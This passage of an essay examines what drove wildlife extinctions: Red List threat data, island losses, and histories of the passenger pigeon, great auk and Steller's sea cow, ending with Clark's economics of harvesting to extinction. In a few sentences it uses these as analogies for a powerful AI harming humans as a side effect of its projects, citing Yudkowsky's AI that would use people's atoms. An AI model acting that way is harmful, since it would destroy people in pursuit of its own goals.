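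One cause can also produce another. Maxwell and his colleagues point out in *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* that a road built for farming can bring in hunters and fires. More than 80 per cent of the species they analysed faced more than one major threat. The chain was longer for Steller's sea cow, a marine mammal that fed on kelp. Hunters killed sea otters, and sea urchins then multiplied and ate most of the kelp. The Red List therefore lists the purple sea urchin as a native species that contributed to the sea cow's extinction, although the process began with hunters, who killed the otters for use and reduced the sea cow's food as a side effect.

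Critics of the focus on alien species similarly suspect that many aliens are "passengers", which spread because people have already disturbed a habitat, and that the disturbance does the real damage. Blackburn and colleagues reply that this description fits native species better. Extinctions in which native species were a cause had an average of 2.57 other causes, compared with 1.00 for those in which aliens were a cause. This is decent evidence that alien species often do harm without much help from other causes, though an assessor who finds rats on an island may stop looking for any others.

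### What killed the last members

A species can lose nearly all its members to one cause and the rest to another. If hunters reduced a seabird species from a million birds to two hundred, all on one island, and cats then killed those two hundred, hunters would account for more than 99.9 per cent of the deaths, but the extinction might not have happened without the cats. The Red List would simply include both causes. The passenger pigeon's extinction is similarly hard to assign to one cause, because the species lost its forests while hunters were shooting and netting it.

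A single storm or a period of inbreeding can also endanger a very small population, though it would hardly affect a large one. The Government of British Columbia advises assessors to treat a natural event as a threat only if other damage has already left the species unable to recover from it. It classes inbreeding and small population size as "limiting factors", not threats, so assessors leave them out of the table. The mammal data in *Diel niche variation in mammalian declines in the Anthropocene* include inbreeding as one of ten kinds of threat, alongside habitat loss and harvesting. If the last twenty animals of a species failed to breed because they were too closely related, the mammal data would list inbreeding as a cause, while British Columbia's method would list only whatever had reduced the population to twenty.

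## Why past extinctions and present threats have different causes

Scientists who rank the causes of wildlife loss get different answers because they count different things. Extinction records cover about a thousand species lost since 1500, and most counts of them rank introduced species as the leading cause. Threat lists cover many thousands of living species, most of them endangered by farming or by the harvesting of wild plants and animals. Studies of recent decline compare the damage from each cause over the past few decades, including damage that hasn't led to extinction, and they rank habitat loss and exploitation well ahead of introduced species. These rankings are compatible, but anyone who relies on only one can get a misleading picture of how humans treat other species.

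### Extinctions since 1500

Bellard and colleagues found that the leading cause of extinction varied by group. The University of Adelaide's *Alien plants and animals drive native species to extinction* (2016) reports that alien species were the most common threat in the extinctions of amphibians, reptiles and mammals. Overexploitation was slightly more common on average across all five groups. Plants must account for this difference, since alien species led among vertebrates as a whole. Exploiting plants means felling or gathering them, so overexploitation's narrow lead is weak evidence about hunting.

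In 2023 IPBES reported that invasive species had played a part in about 60 per cent of documented extinctions, a figure repeated in *Invasive species & extinction*. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) found a link to invasive species for only 34 per cent, or 338 of the 981 species that the Red List gave as extinct or extinct in the wild in October 2023. It attributed the other 66 per cent to other factors, but many of those species probably have no recorded cause. The two estimates therefore probably differ mostly in how they count unexplained extinctions. How these are counted also made a large difference in the 2017 Red List data.

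Peh and Bird also excluded every species whose assessors were unsure about the invader's role when they counted extinctions caused by invasive species alone. That left 84 extinctions, compared with 126 in the 2017 data, and 91 per cent of the 84 were on islands.

Saban and Wiens (2025) looked at where and when 912 species went extinct. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of them lived only on islands, and that almost a quarter of the island losses were in Hawaii. Three-quarters of the extinctions on continents were in rivers and lakes. The leading cause of extinction was invasive species on islands and habitat destruction on continents.

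Other estimates of the islands' share of extinctions are higher, at about 75 per cent in Matthews, Sayol and colleagues (2026), *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene*, and 80 per cent according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). Yet only about a fifth of plant and animal species are confined to islands, by an estimate that Wiens and Saban (2025) use in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. If that fifth suffered two-thirds of the extinctions, island species died out at eight times the rate of other species, or at twelve times the rate if they suffered three-quarters.

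Extinction rates rose steeply through the nineteenth century, peaked early in the twentieth, and have since fallen for plants, arthropods and land vertebrates. Mongabay reports that habitat loss has become a more common cause of extinction over time, while overharvesting and invasive species have become less common causes. The accounts of climate change are harder to reconcile. Mongabay reports both a significant increase in extinctions from it and no clear signal of such extinctions in the last 200 years, while the University of Arizona reports only a lack of evidence for an increase.

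### Threats to living species

Kevin Smith of IUCN compared extinct and threatened species directly in *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (Smith, 2020). He used only the groups that assessors had covered comprehensively in the 2016 Red List, such as mammals, birds, amphibians, sharks, reef-building corals and conifers. This avoids a bias in less complete groups, where assessors may have started with species they already thought were in trouble. It also leaves out land snails, so the rosy wolfsnail's many victims do not affect the result.

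The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a species can have several threats.

| Threat | Share of 291 extinct species | Share of 6,657 threatened species |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive alien species | 56.7% | 25.5% |
| Hunting, fishing, gathering and logging | 46.4% | 68.5% |
| Farming, including fish farming | 22.0% | 63.5% |
| Changes to natural systems, such as waterways and fire | 10.0% | 22.1% |
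| Climate change and severe weather | 6.2% | 19.5% |
| Housing and commercial building | 5.5% | 34.9% |
| Pollution | 3.8% | 21.2% |

Every threat except invasive species affects a larger share of the threatened species than of the extinct ones. This is partly because assessors can still study living species, so they list more threats for them. Smith's figures average about 2.9 broad threats per threatened species and 1.6 per extinct one.

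One way to correct for this is to compare each kind of threat as a share of all the threats listed. Invasive species fall from 36 per cent of the threats listed for extinct species to 9 per cent of those listed for threatened ones. Hunting, fishing, gathering and logging together fall from 30 to 23 per cent, although they affect a larger share of threatened species than of extinct ones. Farming rises from 14 to 22 per cent. Farming, building, mining, transport and changes to natural systems together make up about a quarter of the threats to extinct species and about half of the threats to threatened ones. That total excludes logging, which destroys habitat but which IUCN groups with hunting. Better records alone therefore don't explain the shift toward habitat loss.

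Smith's figures are old, however, and the Red List has more than doubled in size since 2016. The figures also exaggerate some threats at sea, because assessors gave all reef-building corals the same set of potential threats, including overfishing and invasive species. Smith warns that this probably biases the marine results.

More recent reports broadly agree with the table. According to Mongabay's *More than 10,000 species on brink of extinction need urgent action* (2025), farming, ranching and logging are the main threats to critically endangered species, and fishing affects nearly three-quarters of the marine ones. Invasive species remain the top threat to critically endangered invertebrates, affecting about a third. In *The threat of invasive species to IUCN-listed critically endangered species*, Dueñas, Hemming and colleagues (2021) found that invasive species threatened 14 per cent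 of critically endangered birds, mammals and reptiles worldwide, and 28 per cent of those on islands. Rats and cats are still dangerous, but most species now at risk live where other threats are greater.

### Declines in recent decades

A species can lose most of its members without dying out or even being listed as threatened. To find out which of the five direct drivers has recently done the most damage when all kinds are counted, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, combined studies that had compared at least two drivers. They found 45,162 possible studies, screened the titles and abstracts of 3,822, read 575 in full and used 163. Most of the 163 did not cover damage before 1970, and the median starting year for their data was 1983.

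Restricting the analysis to comparisons was sensible because researchers study climate change more than any other driver, so a simple count of papers reporting damage would have ranked it higher.

The method compares the drivers in each study in pairs. The more harmful driver in each pair gets one point and the other gets none, while a tie gives each half a point. If a study finds that habitat loss harmed a region's birds most, hunting less, and pollution least, then before weighting, habitat loss gets two points, hunting one, and pollution none. A comparison counts for more if it covers a wider area, with weights of 1 for local, 3 for regional, 7 for continental and 15 for global studies. It also counts for more if it uses a measure of biodiversity that few other studies used. Otherwise the Red List, which many studies relied on, would have outweighed measures such as the area of mangrove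 forest.

Jaureguiberry and colleagues converted the points into a score from 0, for a driver that lost every comparison, to 4, for one that won them all. Because the score combines comparisons with all the other drivers, a driver can score higher than one that usually outranks it when the two are compared directly.

Land and sea use change ranked first overall and direct exploitation second, but the gap between them could easily be due to chance (P = 0.92). Pollution ranked third. The top two drivers were both significantly ahead of climate change and invasive species.

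Land use change and exploitation tied overall, but their ranking differed between land and sea. On land, land use change ranked significantly above exploitation (P = 0.026). At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. In fresh water, land use change ranked first and pollution second, but the evidence was too weak to show that the drivers differed at all. Exploitation also ranked first in Africa and the Americas, but the differences between regions were not statistically significant.

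The result also depends on the kind of damage. Climate change was the leading cause of changes in which species live together in a place. But for changes in population size, land and sea use change ranked first, exploitation second, and climate change last. Population size is the closest of these measures to extinction.

Nearly 30 per cent of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking, and every driver came first in some studies, so habitat loss may not be the main problem for any particular animal. The ranking also doesn't show how much more damage habitat loss did than the other drivers, because too few studies had measured the size of each driver's effect. And the evidence on populations may be biased towards exploitation, as Jaureguiberry and colleagues admit, because scientists tend to monitor species that people are hunting or fishing.

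### Why islands lost so many species

Before people arrived, many island animals lived without rats, cats or other mammal predators. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* notes that they had little experience of such predators and nowhere to escape to. Some island birds had lost the ability to fly, which did them no harm until hunters and introduced predators arrived.

Introduced animals mostly harmed native ones by eating them. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* counts 117 extinct bird species and subspecies affected by alien predators, compared with 29 affected by disease, 31 by damage to their habitat and 6 by competition. In the full 2016 Red List, Smith found that rats contributed to 95 extinctions and cats to 73. The rosy wolfsnail was next with 43, though others have attributed 134 to it.

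Geography also contributed to past extinctions. Rats that spread across an island can reach every nest of a bird species that lives only there. An invader on a continent usually reaches only part of a species' range, so the animals elsewhere can survive. This helps fill the gap in Torres's construction-site example, because side effects can wipe out a species when the site covers its whole range. Humans are more like a widespread mainland species, so the island record would be a closer match for them only if an AI's projects covered the whole planet.

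Hunting and habitat loss contributed to the island extinctions along with rats. *Island extinctions* (2017) reports that prehistoric settlers brought hunting, habitat loss and introduced predators at the same time, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

### Why the causes changed

Island species that could not survive contact with people often died out quickly. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* reports that many bird extinctions came within a century of colonisation by technologically advanced people. Hawaii has lost about 70 per cent of its native land birds and between 65 and 90 per cent of its land snail species, according to Matthews and colleagues, and Rodrigues, an island in the Indian Ocean, has lost all its endemic reptiles. Species that rats have already wiped out cannot be threatened by them now, so the survivors are more likely to be animals that can cope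 with rats or that live where rats have not arrived.

Meanwhile, farming has spread across the continents, where most species live. The University of Arizona reports that most threatened species are now mainland species facing habitat destruction. Islands still have a disproportionate share of threatened species. According to UC Santa Cruz, 40 per cent of species at risk live on islands, but that is only half the islands' share of past extinctions.

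Farming also tends to drive species extinct more slowly than a new predator does. The rosy wolfsnail eradicated 51 species of one family of Pacific snails in less than ten years. A farmer, by contrast, may clear one valley while a species survives in the next, and the species can become threatened long before anyone clears its last patch. Some plants persist for decades after the damage because old trees or buried seeds survive. Peh and Bird note that a species can take many generations, or even centuries, to die out, a delay that ecologists call extinction debt.

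Extinction records therefore overrepresent causes that kill quickly. Farming's share of past extinctions is probably a poor guide to how many species it will eventually drive extinct, and the increase that Saban and Wiens found in extinctions from habitat loss fits this explanation. The list of threatened species is not a reliable count of future extinctions either, because some of those species will recover or persist without recovering.

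Nobody seems to have measured how much the early loss of vulnerable island species, the spread of farming and delay each contribute to the change. The island effect is the best supported, since the leading cause differs between islands and continents even among species already extinct.

### The dispute over the slowdown

Saban and Wiens argue that some claims of a current mass extinction rest on shaky assumptions, because those claims extrapolate from past island losses even though today's threats are different. They found that a group's past extinctions only weakly predicted how many of its species are threatened now. Wiens also denies that extinctions are speeding up.

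So the two of them disagree with Ceballos and Ehrlich, who had concluded that whole genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate. Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* notes that scientists have argued for many years about whether humans are causing a mass extinction, and what kind of event it is.

The most recent extinctions may be missing from the counts because formal listings lag behind, which probably explains some of the slowdown but not all of it. When Wiens and Saban added "possibly extinct" genera to their separate count of genera, extinction rates were still highest in the decades around 1900, although some decades from the 1960s onward also had fairly high rates.

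Missing species are a bigger problem for less studied groups. Saban and Wiens used data on almost two million species, but assessors have formally evaluated only about 7.5 per cent of known plants and animals. The low extinction rate for arthropods, which make up 77 per cent of animal species, is therefore much less certain than the rates for birds and mammals.

Old extinctions are also missing from the record, which would make early losses look too small. Matthews and colleagues cite an estimate that people caused more than 750 unrecorded island bird extinctions, about one and a half times the known number.

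Brennan-Marquez claims that greater ability makes both coexistence and destruction easier. Humans became far more powerful during the twentieth century, yet recorded extinctions became less frequent after its early decades. This slowdown is better evidence for his claim than the wave of island extinctions after 1500. But extinctions would also have slowed if people had gone on as before and run out of species that were easy to wipe out.

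Some of the improvement comes from a change in behaviour. Wiens partly attributes the decline to conservation work, and the review of 665 conservation trials described by Mongabay found that about two-thirds had improved biodiversity or slowed its loss. For 150 years, rats prevented young tortoises from surviving in the wild on Pinzón, one of the Galápagos Islands. UC Santa Cruz reports that hatchlings began to survive again after people removed the rats. They did this to help the tortoises, whereas the people who first brought rats to such islands had no plans for the tortoises.

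### How much of the killing was deliberate

None of these sources gives a proper estimate of the share of species that people killed deliberately. The nearest category, biological resource use, gives only a rough upper limit, because it also covers accidental catches and the side effects of logging.

For extinct species, that limit is about 46 per cent in Smith's well-studied groups. In the wider 2017 data it is 20 per cent, or 39 per cent excluding species with no recorded cause. Biological resource use was the only known cause for at most a fifth of the species with a recorded cause. Deliberate killing therefore seems to have contributed to a large minority of the extinctions with a recorded cause, but probably caused far fewer on its own. Unrecorded hunting could raise these figures somewhat.

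The pattern is different at sea, although the numbers are small. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* found 20 marine and brackish-water species listed as extinct, 15 of them vertebrates, and attributes the rapid loss of the larger vertebrates to overhunting. The one extinct alga died out because of land use and pollution.

For threatened species, the upper limit rises to 68.5 per cent but is also more uncertain. Smith did not separate deliberate use from unintended effects, and fishers are not usually trying to catch the corals that have overfishing listed among their threats. Even where Morton and colleagues could identify a harmful use, the most common one for birds was the pet trade, in which trappers want the birds alive.

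Jaureguiberry and colleagues ranked the drivers of recent declines but did not measure how many animals each one killed, so we cannot give a percentage for deliberate killing. Their category of exploitation also includes logging. The case for ranking deliberate killing first is probably strongest at sea, where exploitation ranked first and fishing is a large part of it. On land, exploitation ranked second even with logging included, so deliberate killing probably ranks below habitat loss.

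## Species hunted to extinction: the passenger pigeon, the great auk and Steller's sea cow

Hunting and harvesting are among the causes of a large minority of recorded extinctions, but a list of causes doesn't show how hunters could wipe out a whole species when the last few animals are so hard to find. The histories of the passenger pigeon, the great auk and Steller's sea cow show several ways it can happen. These cases are famous partly because hunting was so obviously involved, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

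### The passenger pigeon

In the early nineteenth century the passenger pigeon may have been the most numerous bird in the world, with a population of three to five billion. Scientific American's *3 Billion to Zero* repeats the account of the naturalist John James Audubon, who watched a mile-wide flock pass overhead and block the sun for three days. Even three billion would equal at least a third of the total number of birds in North America today.

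Passenger pigeons fed on acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts. Trees produce large crops of these nuts in some years and almost none in others, so the flocks wandered and nested in huge colonies wherever food was plentiful. Native Americans and European colonists both ate the pigeons. They could not rely on the birds arriving, but could easily kill large numbers when they did.

Passenger pigeons' wandering had protected them from hunters who lived in one place, but it gave them little protection once the telegraph and the railways let professional hunters follow them in the middle of the nineteenth century. The telegraph carried news of where a colony had settled, and trains took hunters to it and brought the birds back to city markets.

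Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, describes a trade in meat and in live birds for sport shooting. The meat trade was clearly killing for use. Sport shooting is less clear-cut because the customers wanted moving targets rather than carcasses, but they too would have lost something if the birds had escaped. The trade was also very wasteful. Many birds spoiled before shipping, and hunters left others to rot on the forest floor.

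Hunters and trappers also disturbed the colonies, sometimes causing adult birds to abandon their nests. The deaths of the abandoned chicks were a side effect, because nobody gained anything from them.

Several states passed laws to protect the pigeon in the 1870s and 1880s, but hunters largely ignored the laws and the states did little to enforce them. By 1900 there were probably no wild pigeons left. People later offered cash rewards for evidence of a wild bird, but nobody ever collected a reward. The last known pigeon, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

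### Hunting, forest clearance and the need for flocks

Settlers were cutting down the eastern forests during the same decades, and Audubon had thought that only the loss of the forest could threaten the species. To separate the effects of hunting and forest loss, Stanton simulated the pigeon population from 1800 to 1900. She ran the simulation with and without commercial hunting, with and without forest clearance, and with three levels of risk that a colony would fail. For each of these twelve combinations she tried 500 sets of assumptions about the bird's biology, which made 6,000 models, and she ran each model a thousand times.

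Clearance roughly halved the breeding habitat. On average, it reduced the population more than hunting did, but it had almost no effect on the risk of near-extinction, which Stanton defined as a fall to 1,000 females.

| Pressure | Reduction in the expected minimum population | Influence on the risk of near-extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Forest clearance | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| Failure of nesting colonies | 34.4% | 25.0% |
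| Commercial hunting | 17.7% | 34.6% |

The expected minimum is the average of the lowest populations reached in each run. The last column covers only the 467 models in which the population ever came close to extinction, all of which included commercial hunting. The rest of the influence came from the bird's biology, especially how fast it could breed.

The two results are compatible. If settlers clear half the forest, the other half can still feed about half the pigeons, and the population may settle at that level. But it will keep falling if hunters keep taking more birds than the survivors can replace. In Stanton's models, this required a maximum kill of more than four million birds a year, which is at the high end of estimates made at the time and close to the most that traders could ship and sell before the meat spoiled. She concludes that a better-run trade might have lasted, with little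 loss to the people who profited from it.

We should be cautious about these results because the average probability of near-extinction across all the models with commercial hunting was only about 1 per cent, yet the passenger pigeon died out. The real kill may have been at the top of Stanton's range, or the models may have omitted something that harmed the birds.

Passenger pigeons relied on large flocks to avoid predators, find food and look for breeding sites, according to *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, a paper on cancer therapy that uses the pigeon as an analogy. As flocks shrank, each remaining bird was in more danger, so the flocks shrank faster. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds* calls it doubtful that any other species depended on company to the same degree. Stanton also thought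 an Allee effect was likely, but she had no data to model it.

If small flocks were bound to die out even without further hunting, hunters could have caused the extinction without tracking down the last pigeons. This would answer an old objection from sceptics of the hunting explanation, who point out that professional hunters should have eased off once colonies became hard to find. The ecologist Enrique Bucher proposed habitat loss as the main cause instead.

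### Were the pigeon's numbers naturally unstable?

Two teams have used DNA from museum specimens to find out whether the pigeon's population was prone to crashes before the railways came. Both estimated the species' effective population size, roughly the number of breeding birds that would account for its genetic variation.

Chih-Ming Hung, Shou-Hsien Li and their colleagues published first, and *Huge population fluctuations could have preceded passenger pigeon extinction* (2014) reports their results. They used the genomes of three birds to calculate an effective population size of about 330,000 over the last million years. A second method gave a lower figure, 170,000 at the population's height, according to Science News' *Passenger pigeon population had booms and busts*. The first estimate is about one ten-thousandth of the number of pigeons alive in the 1800s, a ratio Hung's team considered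 a thousand times lower than normal.

Their explanation was that the population had repeatedly boomed and crashed, as locust populations do. A crash destroys genetic variants that don't come back when numbers recover, so a species that has been through many crashes will have little genetic variation for its population size. Other evidence seemed to fit. Fossil pollen shows that oak cover had been declining for about 9,000 years, and in the team's reconstruction the acorn supply varied greatly from year to year. Europeans may have caused the last boom by planting crops that pigeons could eat and driving out the Native Americans who hunted the birds. On this account, the later hunting coincided with a natural decline.

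Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*. They analysed four full genomes and the mitochondrial DNA of 41 birds. The mitochondrial DNA suggested that the effective population size had been stable for the previous 20,000 years at about 13 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 58 million.

Murray and colleagues explained the low variation by natural selection. When selection favours a mutation, the DNA next to it on the chromosome spreads with it, and other versions of that stretch disappear. Recombination, which shuffles DNA between paired chromosomes, reduces this loss by separating the mutation from the DNA around it. If selection removed the variation, there should be least of it where recombination is rare. They found that variation was indeed low in the middle of the pigeon's large chromosomes,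 where birds have little recombination, and higher at the ends and in the small chromosomes.

A population crash should have reduced variation throughout the genome, so it doesn't explain the pattern well. The band-tailed pigeon, the passenger pigeon's closest living relative, has a population about a thousand times smaller and shows hardly any such pattern. Selection would explain this difference, because it works less efficiently in small populations.

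Beth Shapiro, who conceived the 2017 study, seems to have changed her mind. In 2014 she told Scientific American that she suspected the huge flocks were "something ephemeral". Ben Novak, one of her later co-authors, was already unconvinced that natural processes had played any part in the extinction.

Murray and colleagues have the stronger case on the DNA. Hung's team had assumed that genetic variation follows population size, and the later study gives a good reason why it didn't in this species. But the later study doesn't rule out brief population declines, because an estimate of average numbers over thousands of years would probably miss a fall that followed a few poor acorn crops.

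The two accounts disagree, but both include commercial hunting as a cause of the pigeon's extinction. If Hung is right, the breeding population had sometimes fallen to about 50,000 and had recovered every time. Commercial hunting and the clearing of the forest made the last decline different. Murray and colleagues suggest that the birds had adapted to living in enormous flocks and could not cope once the commercial harvest had reduced their numbers.

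### The great auk

The great auk was a flightless seabird that weighed about 3.5 kilograms and looked like a penguin. It bred on islands on both sides of the North Atlantic and probably once numbered in the millions. People, including the Beothuk of Newfoundland and the Inuit of Greenland, had hunted it for meat and eggs since prehistoric times.

People killed many more great auks after about 1500, when European fishing fleets began to visit Newfoundland. Between 300 and 400 ships came each year, and their crews hunted the auks, which were fat and could not fly. Commercial hunters joined them in the late 1700s to supply the feather trade. Some lived all summer on Funk Island, off Newfoundland, to kill auks.

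The great auk laid one egg a year and did not lay another if someone took it. Even so, historians and biologists had been unsure whether hunting alone could have destroyed the species, because auks had already become scarcer in the eastern Atlantic over the previous 2,000 years, for unknown reasons. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, looked for signs that the species was declining before the fleets arrived. They compared the mitochondrial genomes of 41 auks, the oldest from about 15,000 years ago. Only two birds had identical sequences in the parts of the genome available for all 41. Genetic diversity stayed high until the extinction, with no sign of a long decline.

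That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Genetic data can reveal a long decline, but not a quick collapse in a long-lived bird, so they can't show whether the collapse began before or after the heavy hunting. Mitochondrial DNA is also only one genetic marker, and 41 birds is a small sample.

The team therefore also simulated how many auks people could have killed each year without driving the species extinct. These are some of the results for a starting population of two million, including young birds.

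| Birds killed each year | Eggs taken each year | Simulations that ended in extinction within 350 years |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 25,688 | 0% |
| 200,000 | 25,688 | 79% |
| 210,000 | 25,688 | 100% |
| 210,000 | 0 | 71% |

The risk rises steeply between 180,000 and 210,000 birds because the simulated hunters take the same number every year, however few auks remain. Once they kill slightly more than the population can replace, it starts each year smaller but loses just as many birds to hunting.

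Most of the other assumptions favoured survival. In the simulations, every mature auk bred, every breeding attempt succeeded, and few birds died of natural causes. When Thomas and colleagues used the higher death rate of the razorbill, the auk's closest living relative, killing just 40,000 birds a year led to extinction in 19 to 33 per cent of runs. They think this may be too pessimistic, because a razorbill that loses its egg can lay another.

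Nobody recorded how many auks the fleets took, so Thomas and colleagues based their estimate on a report that two fishing vessels off Funk Island killed about a thousand in half an hour. If 400 ships each spent half an hour a year killing auks at that rate, they would have taken 200,000 a year. This is a rough calculation from one incident, but half an hour a year isn't much, and the figure leaves out the birds killed by feather hunters. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hunting was very likely heavy enough to cause the extinction by itself, though they do not claim to have proved that it did.

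I expect a sceptic to challenge the assumption of a fixed annual kill, since real hunters catch less as animals become rare, as Stanton's simulated pigeon hunters did. But great auks had to come ashore to breed, and hunters knew the islands, so scarcity protected them less than it would have protected a bird that could nest anywhere.

People did nearly all of this killing to use the animals. Some auks probably also drowned in nets or on lines meant for fish, and those deaths would have been a side effect of fishing.

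### The collectors

As the great auk became rare, museums and private collectors began to want its skin and eggs. In June 1844, on the island of Eldey off Iceland, hunters killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a collection. A local fisherman described one killing there that year: "He made no cry. I strangled him" (quoted in Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, *When dates disagree*, 2026).

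Collectors took far fewer great auks than fishermen and the feather trade did, and they would have had little effect on a healthy population. Their demand was dangerous because it grew as the bird became scarcer. Sailors who wanted meat could eat other seabirds, but a collector who lacked a great auk had no substitute. Of the three species, the great auk offers the clearest evidence that people knew the animal was rare, because collectors wanted it for its rarity.

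The pair on Eldey may not have been the last. The IUCN accepts a sighting in Newfoundland in 1852 as probably genuine. Snyderman and colleagues gathered 143 historical reports, gave more weight to the reliable ones, and estimated that the species died out in about 1860 in the north-west Atlantic and about 1851 in the north-east. The uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal, and the north-western one runs from 1825 to 1867. If a few auks did survive in the north-west, the pair the collectors killed was only the last one documented.

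Snyderman and colleagues also mention a story from around 1844 in which someone off St Kilda, in Scotland, believed an auk was a witch who could raise storms. If people killed the bird for that reason, they were trying to remove a perceived threat, and perhaps acting out of hostility too, but that would be a motive for killing one bird, not for exterminating the species.

### Steller's sea cow

Steller's sea cow was a giant marine mammal that grazed on kelp. Europeans first met it in 1741, when the Russian ship *St. Peter* was wrecked on what is now Bering Island, one of the Commander Islands in the North Pacific. The crew were stranded and hungry, and the expedition's leader, Vitus Bering, died on the island. Georg Steller, the ship's naturalist, recorded the animal's anatomy, its habits, and how to kill and eat it (Pyenson, 2024, *How teeth, tusks and horny pads evolved together in sea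 cows*).

The survivors brought home news of an island with plenty of sea cows. Fur traders then stopped there on the way to Alaska and ate the sea cows. By 1768, 27 years after the shipwreck, the animals were gone. Steller's notes, the only careful description of the living animal, remained obscure for more than a century, so they did not help protect it.

The traders and sailors killed sea cows for use, because they wanted the meat and fat. They didn't need railways or a large market to wipe out the species, because only one population survived and it lived beside a route that hungry men kept using.

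Some researchers have argued that a second population of sea cows survived at St Lawrence Island, Alaska, into historical times, which would mean that hunters wiped them out in more than one place. Pyenson, Parham and Velez-Juarbe (2016), in *The dilemma of trade samples and the importance of museum vouchers*, doubt the evidence because it came from bones that were on sale, and there are no museum specimens for others to check.

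*An integrated system to assess marine extinctions* calls the sea cow's extinction by overexploitation "undisputable". That is a little too strong, because there are two other explanations in which hunting played a smaller part.

One is the loss of sea otters, which would have left sea urchins free to eat the kelp. The fur trade of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries cut the world's sea otters from an estimated 150,000–300,000 to about 2,000, according to *Species recovery and recolonization of past habitats*.

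*Reductions in the dietary niche of southern sea otters* confirms that otters protect kelp in this way, but 27 years is a short time for hunters to clear the otters from the Commander Islands, urchins to multiply and strip the kelp, and the sea cows to starve. The traders were also eating sea cows throughout that time. Lost kelp may have weakened the last animals, but it is unlikely to have mattered more than the hunting, and the same men would have been responsible for both.

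The other explanation puts the start of the decline much earlier. *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* found very little genetic variation in the last population, about as little as in the last woolly mammoths, and argued that the species had begun to die out before people reached the region. Its reconstruction of the decline relied on a single animal from the Commander Islands and dated the collapse to about 400,000 years ago. Campos, Bullen and colleagues (2022), in *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context*, objected to the study's assumptions about the population.

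A small island population might have little genetic variation whatever was happening to the species elsewhere, and, as the pigeon shows, it is easy to misjudge past numbers from a genome. In any case, the sea cow had survived for 400,000 years after its collapse and would not have died out in the 1760s without hunting. Hunters killed off the last population, though earlier losses may explain why only one was left.

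### Wanting the animals dead without wanting the species gone

By the earlier test of what they would have lost if the animals had escaped alive, the hunters of all three species meant to kill. The pigeon hunters would have lost income, the feather traders who killed great auks would have lost feathers, and the fur traders who ate sea cows would have lost meat.

But the pigeon hunters and the crews of ships bound for Alaska would have been better off if the *species* had survived. The hunters would still have had a trade in 1900, and the crews could have gone on stopping for meat. Collectors are a more doubtful case, since someone who already owned a stuffed auk might gain if no one could ever get another. Even so, the collectors' known aim was to have specimens, and they could have got them from a surviving species.

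So each extinction was a side effect, although the killing that caused it was deliberate. By contrast, a farmer who shoots wolves to protect his sheep wants fewer wolves, so their extinction would serve his purpose. None of the three hunted species posed much of a danger to the people who killed it, although one great auk was killed because people took it for a witch. These histories therefore don't support Levin's claim that the strong exterminate what might fight back.

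These extinctions don't fit Hawking's dam analogy very well either. The hunters seem to have borne the animals no malice, but hungry sailors needed sea cows for food, whereas the dam's builders have no use for the ants they flood. Yudkowsky's AI, which would use people's atoms, is a much closer match.

People can also foresee an extinction that they don't intend. Stanton applied the Red List criteria to her simulated pigeons for each year. In the runs that ended in extinction, the species was in the threatened categories for an average of 43 years beforehand, and it almost always qualified because its numbers were falling so fast. In more than 90 per cent of those runs it qualified by 1855, ten years after the simulated trade began. Nobody was counting real pigeons in 1855, and flocks still looked enormous. By the 1870s some legislators were worried enough to pass laws, so ignorance is a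 weaker excuse for hunters who disregarded those laws.

Some passenger pigeon hunters may have cared whether the species survived. But a man who put down his net would have lost a day's pay, and another hunter would probably have taken the birds he spared.

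## When it pays to harvest a species to extinction

The mathematician Colin Clark argued in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark 1973), and in a companion article in *Science*, that a rational owner could sometimes make the most money by killing nearly every animal. By this argument, a single owner of all the passenger pigeons, with no rivals to race, would not necessarily have kept enough birds alive to go on selling them. Economists had believed that a sole owner would conserve fish. In 1962 Crutchfield and Zellner concluded from a study of Pacific halibut that a private owner, however impatient, would never let a stock fall below the size that gives the largest lasting catch. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, report that Clark's two articles caused a sensation, but that many economists treated the result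 as a curiosity.

### Animals as an investment

Clark reasoned that an owner can hold wealth as animals or as money. Animals breed and money earns interest, so an owner who cares only about profit will compare the two growth rates.

Let x be the number of animals alive. If nobody hunts them, their number grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K).

In logistic growth, a small population with nothing limiting it grows at a yearly rate r, the intrinsic growth rate. Growth stops when the population reaches K, the carrying capacity, because food or space has run out. The population adds the most animals per year at half of K. A population of x animals adds F(x) a year, so an owner who kills exactly that many keeps it steady.

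An animal sells for p, and catching one when x are alive costs c(x), which usually rises as the animals become scarcer. The discount rate, δ, is how much less the owner values a gain for each year it is delayed. For a company, it is roughly the yearly return the money could earn elsewhere.

Suppose the owner kills one extra animal now and holds the population at the lower level from then on. The sale brings in p − c(x), and investing that sum earns δ(p − c(x)) every year. But the yearly profit from hunting, (p − c(x))F(x), also changes. With one animal fewer, it falls by

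(p − c(x))F′(x) − c′(x)F(x),

where F′(x) is the extra yearly growth that one more animal adds, and c′(x) is the change it makes to the cost of catching each animal. The extra killing pays as long as the interest is greater than this loss. At the most profitable population the two are equal, and dividing both by p − c(x) gives

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ.

In words, the owner should keep animals up to the point where one more would earn the same return as invested money. An extra animal earns its return partly by breeding and partly by making the others cheaper to catch, since c′(x) is negative.

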